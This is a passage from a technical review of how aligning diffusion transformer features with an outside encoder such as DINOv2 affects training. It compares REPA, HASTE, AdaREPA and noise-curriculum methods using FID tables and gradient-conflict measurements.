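The gradients agreed only slightly early in training. Between 400,000 and 600,000 steps, whether they agreed or conflicted depended on the noise level and the checkpoint. The conflict was clear only at four million steps. The gradients agreed more at t = 0.5, where the input shows only coarse structure, than at low noise.

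The proposed explanation is that DINOv2 discards fine detail, which the denoiser increasingly needs at low noise. One experiment partly supports this. When DINOv2 received blurred images, alignment sped up early training almost as much as it did with unblurred ones, so most of alignment's early benefit comes from coarse structure.

The resulting method, HASTE, aligns the denoiser's attention maps as well as its features, then switches off both losses at 250,000 steps for SiT-L and SiT-XL and at 100,000 for SiT-B. For SiT-XL, alignment therefore ends well before the clear conflict appears. Stopping too early harms image quality. With ordinary REPA, stopping alignment at 100,000 steps produced worse images than continuing it, while stopping at 400,000 produced better ones.

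After 500,000 steps, SiT-XL reached an FID of 5.3 with alignment switched off and 8.1 with alignment still on, compared with 7.5 for REPA. But at 400,000 steps the order was reversed, with an FID of 7.3 after alignment had ended and 5.5 while it continued. Wang, Zhao and colleagues mention that training oscillates after 250,000 steps, so the size of the gain depends heavily on the checkpoint. In longer runs with guidance, HASTE reached an FID of 1.42 after 500 epochs, matching REPA's score after 800.

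Hu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Where Should a Diffusion Transformer Meet Its Teacher?*, trained REPA and HASTE again for 400,000 steps. Without guidance, HASTE lowered SiT-XL's FID only from 7.79 to 7.29. With guidance, its FID was slightly worse than REPA's, at 3.06 against 2.91. HASTE helped more consistently in the two smallest models.

### What the conflict implies for two parts

A clearly negative cosine means that some changes that bring block 8 closer to DINOv2 make denoising worse. This would not be expected if the block belonged to a reading part whose only task was to produce features like DINOv2's. The block may carry detail that the last sampling steps need, in which case it contributes to both semantic representation and generation. Or it may hold a semantic representation that suits denoising better than DINOv2's does. In that case a reading part could still exist, but an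 engineer couldn't simply train it to match an outside encoder and leave the rest of the network unchanged.

A cosine near zero looks more like independence, since improving one objective then barely changes the other. But the two objectives could still depend on different directions in the same residual stream, with no division between blocks. Measurements at block 8 alone can't show where such a division would fall.

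### The most useful layer moves towards the input

Hu and colleagues compared alignment at several depths, starting at two points in training. They trained a 12-block SiT-S without alignment and saved it after 100,000 and 200,000 steps. They then continued from each checkpoint for 25,000 steps, aligning one block in each run. The table gives FID on 10,000 images, so the scores aren't comparable with those computed on 50,000.

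| Aligned block | Starting from 100,000 steps | Starting from 200,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 85.1 | 71.3 |
| 9 | 81.8 | 73.9 |
| 12 | 80.9 | 75.0 |

The order of the aligned blocks by FID reversed between the two points in training. At both points, ranking the blocks by the average cosine between the two gradients, measured at each block's output, gave the same order as ranking them by FID.

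Hu and colleagues used this pattern to build AdaREPA, which chooses one block to align at each training step. It is more likely to choose blocks where the gradients have recently agreed more. In SiT-S, it favoured block 9 early on, then block 4, then block 2, without a preset schedule. They suggest that aligning a deep block first helps many blocks acquire semantic structure, and that aligning a shallow one later leaves more blocks free to refine the image.

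This is the most direct evidence that the division moves, because both checkpoints came from ordinary training. It suggests that the boundary shifts towards the input as the network learns. However, the experiment locates the block where outside help is most useful, not the block where semantics are easiest to read. The differences in FID are only about four points in a small model, and repeating the runs with other seeds would show how much of that is due to chance.

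Moving the alignment between blocks, as AdaREPA does, worked about as well as ending it, as HASTE does. On SiT-XL, AdaREPA reached an FID of 7.24 without guidance and 2.73 with guidance, compared with 7.29 and 3.06 for HASTE. Some of the late conflict at block 8 may therefore arise because alignment stays at one block for too long.

The method in *What Visual Generators Need from Teachers* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) phases out alignment once the denoiser's average distance from the encoder's features stops falling. It reached an FID of 18.02 on SiT-B, better than REPA and HASTE. But it also changes which encoder layer supplies the features and gives more weight to patches that are further from their targets, so the score doesn't show how much the timing contributed.

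### Identical networks can develop in a different order

*Steering Training Trajectories in Diffusion Representation Learning* (Rasal, Kori et al., 2026) studies diffusion autoencoders. In these models, an encoder separate from the denoiser reads the clean image, rather than a noisy one, and compresses it into a short list of numbers. The denoiser, a U-Net, receives those numbers through cross-attention and uses them to reconstruct the image from noise.

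The main dataset, Shapes3D, consists of simple rendered scenes that vary in a few known ways, such as the object's shape and the wall's colour. A representation is well disentangled if each of its numbers tracks only one of these properties. Rasal and colleagues trained a small model 25 times, changing only the random seeds. In 13 runs, reconstruction improved before disentanglement. In the other 12, both improved more gradually. All runs ended with similar reconstructions, but the second group had better representations.

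So the same architecture, data and loss can produce either order of learning. Disentanglement after 576,000 images had a correlation of 0.52 to 0.83 with its final value, depending on the score, which suggests that a run's course is partly set early. The researchers found no strong evidence that the seeds for the initial weights or the noise levels determined that course. The split into two groups of runs depended on the autoencoder that supplied the latents. When they trained it five times longer, the runs formed a continuous range, though final disentanglement still varied widely.

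The U-Net's skip connections may let it reconstruct images without relying on the encoder's representation. Removing the skip features had mixed effects on disentanglement and badly damaged reconstruction, raising a perceptual error score from 0.002 to 0.157. The method instead puts adjustable gates on the skip connections. These gates start almost closed and can open during training.

The method also starts training on fairly clean inputs, with the noise level t between about 0.007 and 0.5, then widens this range to between about 0.0025 and 0.92 over the first 32,000 steps. The table gives the average of three disentanglement scores over ten seeds, and the average standard deviation between seeds.

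| Training method | Disentanglement | Variation between seeds |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.656 | 0.093 |
| Different loss weights for noise levels | 0.767 | 0.078 |
| Different weights and noise curriculum | 0.690 | 0.063 |
| Full method, with gates | 0.757 | 0.039 |

The full method, which also uses a more compact encoder, more than halves the variation between seeds. Its average is slightly lower than with the new loss weights alone, so it improves consistency more clearly than quality. Starting with noisy inputs instead gave nearly the same average, 0.746, but almost twice the variation, 0.075. However, on Cars3D, a set of rendered cars, one disentanglement score rose from 0.208 to 0.527 with ten tokens, but its variation also rose, from 0.035 to 0.112.

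These results matter for the two-part proposal because they concern whether the generating part learns to use the representation it receives. An ordinary denoiser has similar shortcuts, since the noisy latent can reach its late blocks through the residual stream, so one training run might depend on early semantic features more than another even if both produce equally good images. Studies of where a denoiser represents semantic information could miss this variation if they use only one seed.

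### Noise allocation and prediction targets

Changing how training is spread across noise levels can also affect an ordinary transformer. *Elucidating Representation Degradation Problem in Diffusion Model Training* (2026) tests one such method, RPDM, which uses no outside encoder. At t = 0, 0.25 and 0.5, its features after 800 epochs gave higher probe accuracy than those of a SiT trained for 1,400 epochs. REPA, also trained for 800 epochs, scored higher still. Image quality again improved along with the features. On CIFAR-10, RPDM lowered FID from 26.54 to 19.31 and made the deep layers' activations vary in more directions, especially in the last layer.

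The prediction target also matters, but its effect depends on the architecture. Class features were weak in the plain pixel transformer that predicted velocity, but Liang, Kou and colleagues found much stronger ones in the main blocks of DeCo, PixelDiT and DiP. These three networks also predict velocity, but a separate path carries the noisy pixels to the output.

Even a very simple path helped generation. Liang, Kou and colleagues multiplied the noisy input by a single learned number and added the result to the output. With this path, the velocity model, which had barely worked without it, reached an FID of 9.99.

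### Direct comparisons between schedules

Only some of these training choices have direct comparisons under matched conditions.

| Choice | Networks compared | Comparison still needed |
|---|---|---|
| Continuing or ending alignment | SiT-B, SiT-L and SiT-XL | A sudden stop against Liu and colleagues' gradual decay |
| Fixed or moving alignment | Four sizes of SiT | Either one after a warmup |
| Low noise first or high noise first | Diffusion autoencoders with U-Nets | The same orders in a SiT, with probes at every layer |
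| Clean-image or velocity prediction | Transformers on pixel patches | Both targets at successive checkpoints |

The first gap matters because HASTE and the warmup method both reduce alignment over time. Liu and colleagues compare their method with REPA, and Hu and colleagues include HASTE but not the warmup method. The third gap matters because a noise curriculum could change when semantic features form, which layers hold them, or both, and disentanglement in a separate encoder doesn't show either change.

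Repeating the selective-damage test at successive checkpoints would show when later blocks start to depend on semantic features. This may happen long after a probe can first decode those features.
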